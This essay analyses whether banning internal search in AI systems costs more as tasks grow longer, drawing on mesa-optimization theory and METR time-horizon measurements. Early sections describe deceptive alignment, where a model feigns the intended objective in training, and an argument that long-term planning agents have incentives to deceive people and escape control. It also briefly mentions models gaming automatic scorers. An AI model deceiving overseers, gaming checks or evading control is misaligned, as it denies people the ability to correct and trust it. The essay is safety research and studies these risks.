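# Does the cost of denying AI systems internal planning grow with the length of the task?

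## The proposal to forgo internal search, and the argument that its cost grows

One proposal for safer AI is to build systems without internal search, which is computation inside a neural network that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates their consequences and picks among them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs score well. The resulting algorithm, which nobody writes by hand, may be a large collection of rules of thumb, or it may include something closer to what a chess player does when she considers the possible replies before making a move. A common objection to the proposal is that lacking internal search is a small disadvantage on short tasks, but a growing one as valuable work moves to long tasks that AI systems carry out without supervision.

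### Search inside a network, and the objectives it may serve

A network that has learned to get through a maze may have stored the list of turns, or it may work out each time where several routes lead and output the one that reaches the exit. Its behaviour on that maze is the same either way, so only an inspection of its internals would reveal which algorithm it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system, is an optimizer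 because its designers built in a tree search over the network's own representation of future states. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar procedure without anyone building it in.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A language model makes one for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so any search inside the pass has to fit into a fixed number of layers. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this reasoning comes from a forward pass, but the written text lies outside the pass. The model takes that text as input for the next pass, and people can read it too.

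Hubinger and colleagues coined the word "mesa-optimizer" (*mesa*, below, as the opposite of *meta*, above) for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Programmers specify the base objective, which the training procedure uses to select networks. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective that the model uses to select actions, which is whatever objective happened to go with good scores during training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so an agent that searches for routes to red things scores just as well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, that agent would navigate competently to the red objects. They also draw an analogy to biological evolution, which selected human beings for the spread of their genes but produced brains that plan for other things, including a life without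 children.

The worry is that a system's skill may carry over to new situations when the intended objective does not. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues described, called deceptive alignment, a capable mesa-optimizer behaves during training as if its objective were the intended one. They did not think the systems of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they acknowledged in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. If a system can push steadily towards a bad outcome using only rules of thumb, forgoing search is less of a safeguard than it looks. The case for forgoing search nonetheless starts from a remark in the same paper that developers might not have to align a mesa-objective at all if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from occurring.

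### Why training may favour search

Prevention would be easy if training had no tendency to produce search. Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect one, the main one being generalization to varied environments. They measured optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Suppose an environment has *N* different situations, each of which needs a completely distinct policy, and suppose that training supplies *P* bits in total. To obtain a network that can do *x* bits of search when it runs, training must spend *f(x)* of them. The rest goes into tuned rules of thumb and has to stretch over all *N* situations, while the *x* bits of search are available in full each time. If training maximizes the total for each situation, it settles on

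x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with P − f(x) ≥ 0.

They left *f* open. With *f(x)* = *x*² and *P* = 10,000, values invented here purely for illustration, the formula also yields the price of forgoing search, that is, of forcing *x* to zero:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
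| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The loss rises steeply with the number of distinct situations, but the formula does not include the length of the task. A long task may involve more unfamiliar situations than a short one, but not if it just repeats one routine. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that the difficulty of learning to search hardly depends on *N*. They also noted that *x* is limited because a network can do only so much computation when it runs.

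The other main reason is that training tends towards simple solutions, and a short search routine can replace a very long list of stored answers. Writing down the turns needed to get through one large maze takes many bits, but a general method for solving mazes takes few, so training on even a single maze might produce a maze-solver. Both reasons apply to Go, chess and shogi, which have an enormous range of positions and one strategy that works across all of them, tree search guided by learned judgement. In 2019 the best programs for these games had that search written in by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like it internally.

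They added a reason that has become stronger now that so many systems learn from human text. People plan, so a network that predicts what people do may need a mechanism for planning, which it could also use for other purposes.

Other conditions work against search. On this account, developers who use far more computation to train a model than to run it should mostly get tuned rules of thumb. A penalty on running time also discourages search, because it favors answers worked out in advance. A network that cannot store intermediate results between runs has less room for a long search. And since training improves networks in small steps, it may never reach a search algorithm that brings no benefit until most of its parts are in place. A developer who wanted to keep search out could use several of these conditions, and could also keep the range of training tasks narrow, for instance by building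 many specialized services instead of one general system. Checking that a network does not search is harder. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that researchers can see little of what happens inside a network, though later experiments on game-playing networks have made look-ahead partly testable.

### Four restrictions that are easy to confuse

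Proposals to limit planning differ in what they forbid, and the performance lost under one is weak evidence of the loss under another. The narrowest proposal forbids only search inside the forward pass. A language model may still compare options in writing, and a separate program may still prompt it for candidate steps and compare them. Any remaining planning then happens in text or ordinary code, where people can inspect it. Unless otherwise noted, "the ban" below means this restriction. A restricted system has no internal search, and the capability penalty is the performance it loses compared with an otherwise equal system that has it.

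A stricter rule would also forbid written reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a safety measure, and it would be an odd one, since it removes the part of the computation that people can read. The stricter rule matters because experimenters can easily tell a model to answer without reasoning first, but they have no comparable way to turn off search inside the forward pass. The performance lost without written reasoning is therefore much easier to measure, and readers can easily mistake it for the performance lost under a ban on internal search. Written reasoning also lets a model store intermediate results from one forward pass to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to help search.

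Other rules would target outside planners, meaning search programs or scaffolds separate from the network. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, describes two ways to control an agent. A language model can do it through its own chain of thought, or an external controller can split the task into parts, give them to the model and coordinate the answers. The controller may sample several answers and keep the best, or it may run Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Forbidding outside planners could well undermine the ban on internal search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coded search reduces the benefit of learned search, because the network no longer has to do the search itself.

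Finally, developers can refuse to train on long-run outcomes. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) recommends training AI systems to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them, rather than rewarding whatever turned out well. This does not itself restrict internal search. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes describes Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which the system may brainstorm for five hours with no human able to see what happens. It must have no contact with the outside world during that time, and training signals must never pass through the real consequences of its actions. According to Byrnes, Ought's version puts more weight on limiting such opaque computation, which brings it closer to the ban on internal search.

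A limit on planning depth is another kind of restriction. The "short time horizon" agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) can search without restriction within the next *N* time steps but no further, although it keeps acting indefinitely. It never develops a new capability whose benefits would come more than *N* steps later.

The best-known regulatory proposal in this area is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024). It covers long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. A sufficiently capable agent of this type has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, since they might otherwise withhold its reward or switch it off. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would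 uncover this tendency, so they would forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Their proposal is closest to the rule against training on long-run outcomes, because it depends on what a system is designed to achieve and how capable it is, not on where the planning takes place. It would cover a long-term planner whether it searched inside a network, in written text or through an outside program, but it would not cover a network that searched internally for a goal a few seconds away. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said he would exempt systems that purely imitate human beings, because their output is no more competent than a person's, even if the imitator does "crazy calculations" internally. A ban on internal search would cover those calculations if they amounted to search. He also described a design that would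 keep a reinforcement learner, a system trained by reward, in a sealed room where it pursues only the reward of the current episode, which ends before the door opens. That agent may plan freely, but plans that reach beyond the room would not increase its reward.

### The argument that the ban will not last

The objection to the ban has four premises and a conclusion:

1. On short tasks the ban costs little.
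2. The cost rises with the length of the task.
3. Valuable work is moving to long tasks that AI systems carry out on their own.
4. Developers will not bear a cost that keeps rising.

So the ban will not last.

No one seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from writers who were mostly discussing some other restriction, which affects how strongly each part supports it.

Byrnes comes closest to stating the first two premises together. He asks how much more powerful one company's AI system would be if it dropped process-based supervision while its rival kept it. He thinks the difference may be zero or even negative today, but will be ["super high"](#) once AI systems are close to transforming the economy.

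Byrnes's reason depends on the length of the project. A system that only optimizes how its next step looks will not take steps that depend on a lot of earlier context, unless the auditors are willing to do work comparable to redoing the project up to that point. But this is the cost of giving up training on outcomes, not of banning internal search. Ought expects the same restriction on training to help on long tasks, where outcomes arrive too late to train on. Byrnes says less about the ban itself. If developers allowed only a small amount of opaque computation between outputs, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but would doubt that the system could do much useful work. He doesn't claim that this cost changes with the length of the task.

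Hubinger and colleagues support the idea that easy tasks need no search with the example of tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with simple rules. In their model, the benefit of search on harder tasks depends on variety, as the table shows. The more recent *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) deals directly with sequences of decisions. It proves that an agent that scores each step on its own can end up arbitrarily far from the best outcome, and that in some environments where every such strategy fails, a single step of look-ahead avoids the failure. This is good evidence that some long tasks need planning, but it does not show that the planning must happen inside a forward pass, since an outside planner could supply it under the ban. The second premise needs the stronger claim that written reasoning and outside planners cannot make up for the missing search, and that the shortfall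 grows as tasks get longer.

The fullest source for the third and fourth premises is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It compares "tool" AI, which only gives answers for people to act on, with "agent" AI, which acts by itself. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast, so the gain from removing the human grows as the algorithm improves. Gwern concludes that restraint is unstable because users of agents will outcompete users of tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Part of the third premise can be measured using the time horizon, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines as the length of task, in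 human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed level of reliability.

But the ban applies to internal search, which is a different matter from whether a system is a tool or an agent. Google Maps, the stock example of a tool, searches by comparing many routes and displaying the best one, yet it has no agency. A restricted system that carried out a week's work through written reasoning and an outside planner would be an agent without internal search. Gwern's economic case shows why companies want systems that act alone for long stretches, but it is relevant to the ban only if such systems need internal search, which depends on the argument's second premise.

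The fourth premise also depends on who imposes the ban. Byrnes's comparison of two companies assumes that each is free to drop the restriction, so a growing penalty favors whichever company does. A law of the kind that Cohen and colleagues want would bind both companies, and Cohen would use treaties or limits on access to computing resources to reach developers in other countries. Gwern grants that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

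## What task horizon means and how fast it has grown

The argument against the ban is about long tasks, but writers on AI use "long" and "horizon" for three different quantities. Task length is how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The number of steps is how many decisions or actions the task requires in sequence, which *The Horizon Gap* calls the task's horizon. Look-ahead depth is how many future steps a person or system must consider to choose the current step well. A task can be high on one of these and low on another.

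### A ledger, a chess combination and a research project

A task can take many hours and steps but have hardly any look-ahead depth. An accountant who reconciles a company's ledger with its bank statements may need a week and several thousand steps, but she matches the entries one at a time, and her work on Monday depends almost not at all on what she will do on Thursday. If she makes a mistake, the totals will disagree and she can go back to look for it.

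By contrast, a chess combination can take little time but require looking many moves ahead. Suppose a player can give up her queen and force checkmate on her fifth move. If she is strong, she may see this within a minute. But the first move looks like a blunder to anyone who has not followed the line through all five of her moves and the four replies.

A research project probably combines all three. It takes months and thousands of steps, and a few early decisions, such as which data to collect, determine what the team can find out a year later. Much of the remaining work needs less foresight, because the researchers can revise the plan after each result.

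A system denied internal planning should lose most on tasks that need deep look-ahead, where the right step depends on what happens many steps later. A ledger ten times as long takes ten times as many hours but needs no more look-ahead, so its length gives no reason to expect a larger penalty. For the penalty to rise with task length, longer tasks must also need deeper look-ahead, or at least be more varied, since variety is what made search valuable in the model by Hubinger and colleagues. Researchers have measured how long tasks take humans, rather than how deep or varied the tasks are.

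Agents also fail on long tasks for reasons that have little to do with planning. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes the number of steps from how much text a model can attend to at once, and from whether information persists between steps. Its examples of failure include agents losing track of an earlier decision and declaring a half-finished job done. Better memory might fix the first problem, and better checking might fix the second, without the agent planning further ahead.

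### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measurements of task length come from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with METR's current measurements, defines one task as a coherent piece of work that people cannot trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, much of the ledger would be a very short task repeated many times. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows the earlier attempts. The definition excludes the most obvious cases of tasks that are long but not difficult. It does not select for look-ahead depth, though, because debugging depends mostly on remembering the past, and a programmer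 who can try a fix and see what happens has less need to foresee the result.

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours would give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that for 29% of tasks METR uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid measurement.

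To test an AI model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its actions, and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. METR then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on time and tokens. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model gamed the scorer.

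METR then fits a curve for each model that predicts the probability of success *p* from the human time *t*:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length at which log₂ *t* = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% time horizon is the length at which log₂ *t* = (α − 1.39)/β, where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. When fitting the model, METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no one family dominates the fit.

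The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's original task set is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. With *t* in minutes, these two points imply an α of about 3.3 and a β of about 0.41. The same curve would predict 71% success on tasks that take a person one hour and 30% on twenty-hour tasks. Success declines gradually with task length, so a model with a five-hour horizon still fails many one-hour tasks.

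A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If runs were independent and had the success probabilities that the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

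The curve also does not explain why success falls with length. Success might fall because each additional hour adds another chance of a fatal mistake, or because longer tasks more often contain a problem that the model cannot solve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a 2026 study that applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, uses the logistic curve for convenience and does not claim that it describes how a model's reasoning breaks down. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyzes METR's records of individual runs and concludes that horizon curves alone cannot identify how the risk of failure builds up within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help identify this, but only under assumptions that the data do not verify.

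The horizon also depends on both the model and its scaffold. When METR replaced its own testing software with a system from the UK AI Security Institute, the estimate for GPT-4o on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both new estimates fell within the uncertainty intervals for the earlier ones. METR does nothing to prevent search inside the network in these tests, so the time horizons describe unrestricted systems and do not show how much of the performance comes from that search.

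### From minutes to most of a day

METR published the first five estimates in the table when it released its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
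| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

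METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so its later lists differ somewhat from the January figures. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model's task horizon at roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. When METR added the model, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure is best read as "at least 16 hours".

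The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks used. METR estimates 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year. The estimate is 131 days from 2023 onwards, or a factor of 7 a year, and 89 days from 2024 onwards, or a factor of 17. The older task set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. With the new tasks, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the 89-day figure, which is based on the shortest period of data.

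Still, the growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours. She does not take that number literally, but concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

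### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are more open-ended or should take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to METR's 131 days since 2023.

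The models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks.

These results matter for the ban because fast feedback can replace foresight. A model that writes code can run the tests, see what fails and try again. Someone who chooses a research direction has to judge it long before the outcome is known, which is closer to the chess player's position. If models are weak at such judgments, their progress on programming tasks may overstate their progress on tasks with great look-ahead depth. But METR's two examples are poor evidence that missing look-ahead is the cause. Scoring an argument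 involves no sequence of actions, and a badly designed evaluation may reflect poor knowledge of what researchers find useful. The weakness could also come from training. Developers have used reinforcement learning to great effect in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

### Few long tasks, wide intervals

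Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. METR measured how long people took on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The scale therefore has the fewest tasks, and the least certain task lengths, in the range that matters most to the argument about long tasks.

METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans more than three and a half doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

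Testing on more long tasks narrows the uncertainty in these estimates. When METR raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

A company that leaves an agent to work unsupervised will usually want it to succeed much more than half the time. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the older tasks by a factor of almost eleven. METR reports very similar trends at both success rates and expects the same at higher ones. But to measure a 99% horizon accurately, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

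### Whether twice the time means twice the jump

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a smooth function of it that could curve but never decrease, and estimated its shape from all the models together. The fuller of their two versions also gives each task its own difficulty, inferred from which models solve it. The smooth function then gives the average difficulty of tasks with a given human time.

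The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, the time humans need grows fifteenfold, or almost four doublings, while the difficulty for AI barely changes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart.

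Nguyen and Fithian tested their two versions on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Both predicted success better than a version of METR's curve on all twelve measures, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same curve. Their correction therefore affects the interpretation of progress in the GPT-4 era much more than that of the recent figures. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

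Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without using human task times. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on its tasks even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

This is the closest thing in METR's data to a test of whether longer tasks are harder. Longer software tasks mostly are, with one large exception. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the relation between length and difficulty should stay linear beyond that. It may flatten again or become steeper. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.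 Difficulty is also different from look-ahead depth, since a task can be hard for a model because it needs obscure knowledge or because the instructions are easy to misread.

### The dispute over realism

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are contrived, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task. None involves other agents who cooperate or compete, few require economical use of a limited resource, and very few carry heavy penalties for mistakes.

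The last item on that list matters most for the ban. When mistakes do little harm, an agent can get far by trial and error. In the chess combination, one wrong move loses the queen for nothing, so the player has to see the whole line first. A set of tasks where mistakes do little harm will contain few problems like this, so AI systems could improve quickly on it while improving slowly at deep planning.

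METR concedes much of Witkin's first point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rated its tasks on sixteen factors that make work "messy". The average task has 3.2 of them, and no task has more than eight. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. In a related study, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who lacks background on the project, so its figures probably overstate how long the work would take an experienced insider.

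Witkin also objects that METR relies on a small and biased sample of people. This weakens the absolute numbers more than the trend. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. That is hard to rule out because METR has measured human times for only five of the longest tasks. Still, newer models solve tasks in this set that older ones could not, and errors in the human times cannot explain that.

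It is still unclear how well the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents doubled their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks from 23% to 46% between March and October.

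## How a capability penalty is measured, and what a fixed one does as tasks lengthen

The penalty for denying a system internal planning could be measured by training two systems that differ only in whether they can search internally, then testing both on the same tasks. Developers cannot yet do this with language models. Even without test results, arithmetic shows that a penalty can stay constant by one measure while growing without limit by another. The claim that the penalty grows with task length therefore means little without a specified measure.

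### Four ways to state one loss

The simplest measure of a capability penalty is the difference in success rate on a given task, or on tasks of similar length. If the unrestricted system completes 50% of ten-hour tasks and the restricted one completes 25%, the penalty is 25 percentage points. Someone buying ten-hour work needs that number, but it doesn't measure the penalty on one-hour or hundred-hour tasks.

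Another measure is the factor by which the time horizon shrinks. If the 50% horizon falls from ten hours to five, the factor is two. This single number describes the penalty at every task length and success rate, provided that success falls equally steeply with length for both systems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some support for that condition. Curves that shared one slope across all models predicted success on task families left out of the fitting better than curves with a separate slope for each model, and Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on eleven of their twelve measures. However, none of those models was under a ban, and a ban could change the slope.

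A company worried about competitors would probably want to know the lag in months, meaning how long ago the best unrestricted systems had the restricted system's current horizon.

The loss can also be stated as the extra training computation the restricted system would need to catch up. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of this kind for techniques that improve a model after its initial training. To apply it to a penalty, one would train both systems with the same computation *C*, then estimate the larger amount *C′* that the restricted system would need to match the unrestricted one. The penalty is *C′*/*C*. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on many benchmarks, asking a model to think step by step improved performance as much as increasing its training computation more than ninefold,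 so a ban on written reasoning would have carried a penalty of at least nine on those benchmarks.

They warned that a fivefold gain on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the multiplier as dependent on the amount of computation used in training, because some improvements are worth more in larger runs. A restriction that reduces effective computation by a factor of three in a small experiment may therefore reduce it by a different factor in a large one.

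### A constant chance of failure

To get from a horizon to a success rate, one needs a rule for how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. The minutes are those a human would need, not those the agent takes. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because it must succeed twice. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The curve with this property is an exponential, and since success at the horizon *H* is 50% by definition, success on a task of length *T* is

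success = 2^(−T/H).

Ord calls *H* the agent's half-life, a term from radioactive decay. He explains the pattern by proposing that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. In this model, an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

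The table applies this rule to an unrestricted system with a horizon of ten hours and a restricted one with a horizon of five.

| Task length | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted | Difference | Attempts per success, unrestricted | Attempts per success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 87% | 6 points | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2 | 4 |
| 30 hours | 12.5% | 1.6% | 11 points | 8 | 64 |

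Halving the horizon has the same effect as doubling the task's length, so the restricted success rate is always the square of the unrestricted one. The expected number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate. The restricted system therefore needs 7% more attempts than the unrestricted one on one-hour tasks, twice as many on ten-hour tasks and eight times as many on thirty-hour tasks. The ratio doubles with every additional ten hours. But the loss in percentage points peaks on ten-hour tasks and then shrinks, because both systems fail most of the time on longer tasks.

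The attempt counts assume that someone can recognize a success and that the attempts are spread over different tasks. Retrying one task helps less. Nguyen and Fithian found that most sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, which suggests that a restricted system would keep failing many of the tasks it fails, however often it tried.

### A curve that falls more slowly

METR's logistic curve leads to a milder result. In terms of the horizon, it is

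success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. It is the slope that METR uses in its 2026 note. The β in the earlier formula with log₂ *t* is 0.693 times *b*, because it gives the fall in log-odds for each doubling of length. With *b* = 1, the same two systems compare as follows.

| Task length | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted | Difference | Attempts per success, unrestricted | Attempts per success, restricted |
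|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 83% | 8 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 33% | 17 points | 2 | 3 |
| 30 hours | 25% | 14% | 11 points | 4 | 7 |

The odds of success on this curve are (*H*/*T*)^*b*. Shrinking the horizon by a factor *r* therefore divides the odds by *r*^*b*, whatever the length of the task. Here the odds halve on both a one-hour task and a thousand-hour task. The restricted system needs 1.75 times as many attempts on a thirty-hour task, and the ratio never exceeds two.

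The two models give similar results on short tasks and very different results on long ones. On a hundred-hour task, the half-life model gives about a thousand attempts per success for the unrestricted system and a million for the restricted one, while the logistic model gives 11 and 21. The cost of the ban rises with task length in both models, but when the factor is two, the rise is ruinous only in the half-life model.

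### Which form fits the data

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He made no formal comparison and preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one free parameter instead of two. He also noticed that the people in METR's data did not follow an exponential curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

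Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, adding a parameter that lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. The fitted risk fell for every AI model, and it fell faster for humans. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the risk fell across all the models. The Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well. Each fit seven models better, and the logistic was slightly ahead overall. In METR's own test on left-out task families, a logistic curve with a shared slope did best, with the Weibull and the ordinary logistic close behind.

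So the second table is the better guide for METR's tasks, at least in the middle of the range. At high reliability, we cannot tell from the data which table is better. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

But a curve drawn through many tasks can fall slowly even if each task follows the half-life model. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and two hours on the other half. On 20-hour tasks its average success is about 25%, almost all from the easier tasks. On 40-hour tasks it is 12.5%, twice the 6% that squaring would give, because the agent already fails almost all the harder tasks at 20 hours. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any logistic curve with *b* at or below one can come from such a mixture. Hamilton's result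 therefore does not show that agents become safer the longer they work.

The same study used repeated runs to check whether the risk of failure falls during a task, and found no sign that it does. For the five strongest models on METR's original tasks, the runs suggest that the risk rises. That conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and on the newer task set the rise disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on.

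Experiments that directly lengthen a task avoid the mixing problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to test whether accuracy follows an exponential decay, a threshold or a straight line as tasks lengthen. Exponential decay fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then dropped. The paper did not test the logistic curve, so the results are only indirect evidence against it.

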